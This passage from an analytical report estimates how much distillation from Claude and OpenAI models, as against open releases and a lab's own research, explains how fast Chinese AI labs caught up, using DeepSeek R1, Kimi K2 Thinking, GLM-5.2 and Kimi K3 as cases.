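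Even a correct figure for diffusion wouldn't show how much of it was distillation, and the effect of stopping distillation depends on that share. In the model, while the leader keeps moving at speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/d, where the follower advances as fast as the leader. In the example above, if distillation made up a tenth of d and the leaders stopped it, the lag would eventually grow from six months to 6.7. If it made up half, the lag would grow to 12 months. Both figures assume that the follower wouldn't respond by doing more research of its own.

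Open releases can spread knowledge quickly without secret accounts. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese labs began building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many roughly matched the best open models in about six months. They could study DeepSeek's published weights and methods, though some may also have distilled closed models.

Raman and colleagues measured how strongly developers on Arena catch up in the categories where they trail. For every 10 points further a developer trailed its best rival in a category, it gained 4.8 more points at its next release, with a standard error of about 1.2. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases, and strongest among weaker models. Luck could explain some of it, because a model with an unluckily low score tends to be followed by one with a higher score, but their checks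 suggested that luck couldn't explain all of it.

Distillation could produce this convergence if labs copied the answers they most needed, but so could a lab noticing a poor mathematics score and spending more on mathematics training. Raman and colleagues say they haven't shown what caused the convergence, and their data contain nothing about how anyone trained a model.

scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration. Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, but scaling01 didn't think this was a particularly good estimate. The leaders may have shown followers which direction to take, and labs can train directly for the visible skills that the index rewards. scaling01 had also looked at the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.ai, whose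 risky bets had paid off, which makes the acceleration look more general than it was.

### R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Distillation probably explains very little of R1's match with o1 in mathematics. R1-Zero made its large gains on the AIME without worked solutions, and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning. Text from ChatGPT in the base model's training data may have affected R1's style and perhaps some of its general knowledge. DeepSeek benefited from OpenAI's work mainly by learning that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked, so R1 is a case of fast following.

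The evidence is too thin to say confidently how much imitation explains Kimi K2 Thinking's lead. Its best results were in tool use, one of the abilities Anthropic says Moonshot wanted from Claude. But Anthropic published its count of Moonshot's exchanges with Claude three months after K2 Thinking's release and didn't say how many took place before the release. A lab can train tool use by rewarding correct answers to hard search questions, or it can start from recordings of a stronger model at work, and Moonshot could easily have done both.

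GLM-5.2 shows clearer traces of Claude, but they are mostly in its style and could have come from public text. Most of the Z.ai traffic that Anthropic counted came after the model's release on 13 June. Z.ai had also changed its training method to let the model practise on much longer tasks, which is a good explanation for its progress in coding. Distillation may have helped, but the known exchanges with Claude can't account for much of GLM-5.2's performance.

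Distillation from Claude seems most likely to have mattered for K3, because Moonshot had months of access and a large volume of exchanges. Greenblatt's estimate gives a rough idea of how much it helped. If K3's pretraining was eight months behind and the finished model was four and a half to six months behind, post-training recovered two to three and a half months. Some of that must have come from Moonshot's own work, so distillation probably saved less. It could have saved more if Moonshot's post-training would otherwise have lagged even further than its pretraining. Even without distillation, K3 would still have been a very large and capable model, but it might not have taken first place from Fable 5.
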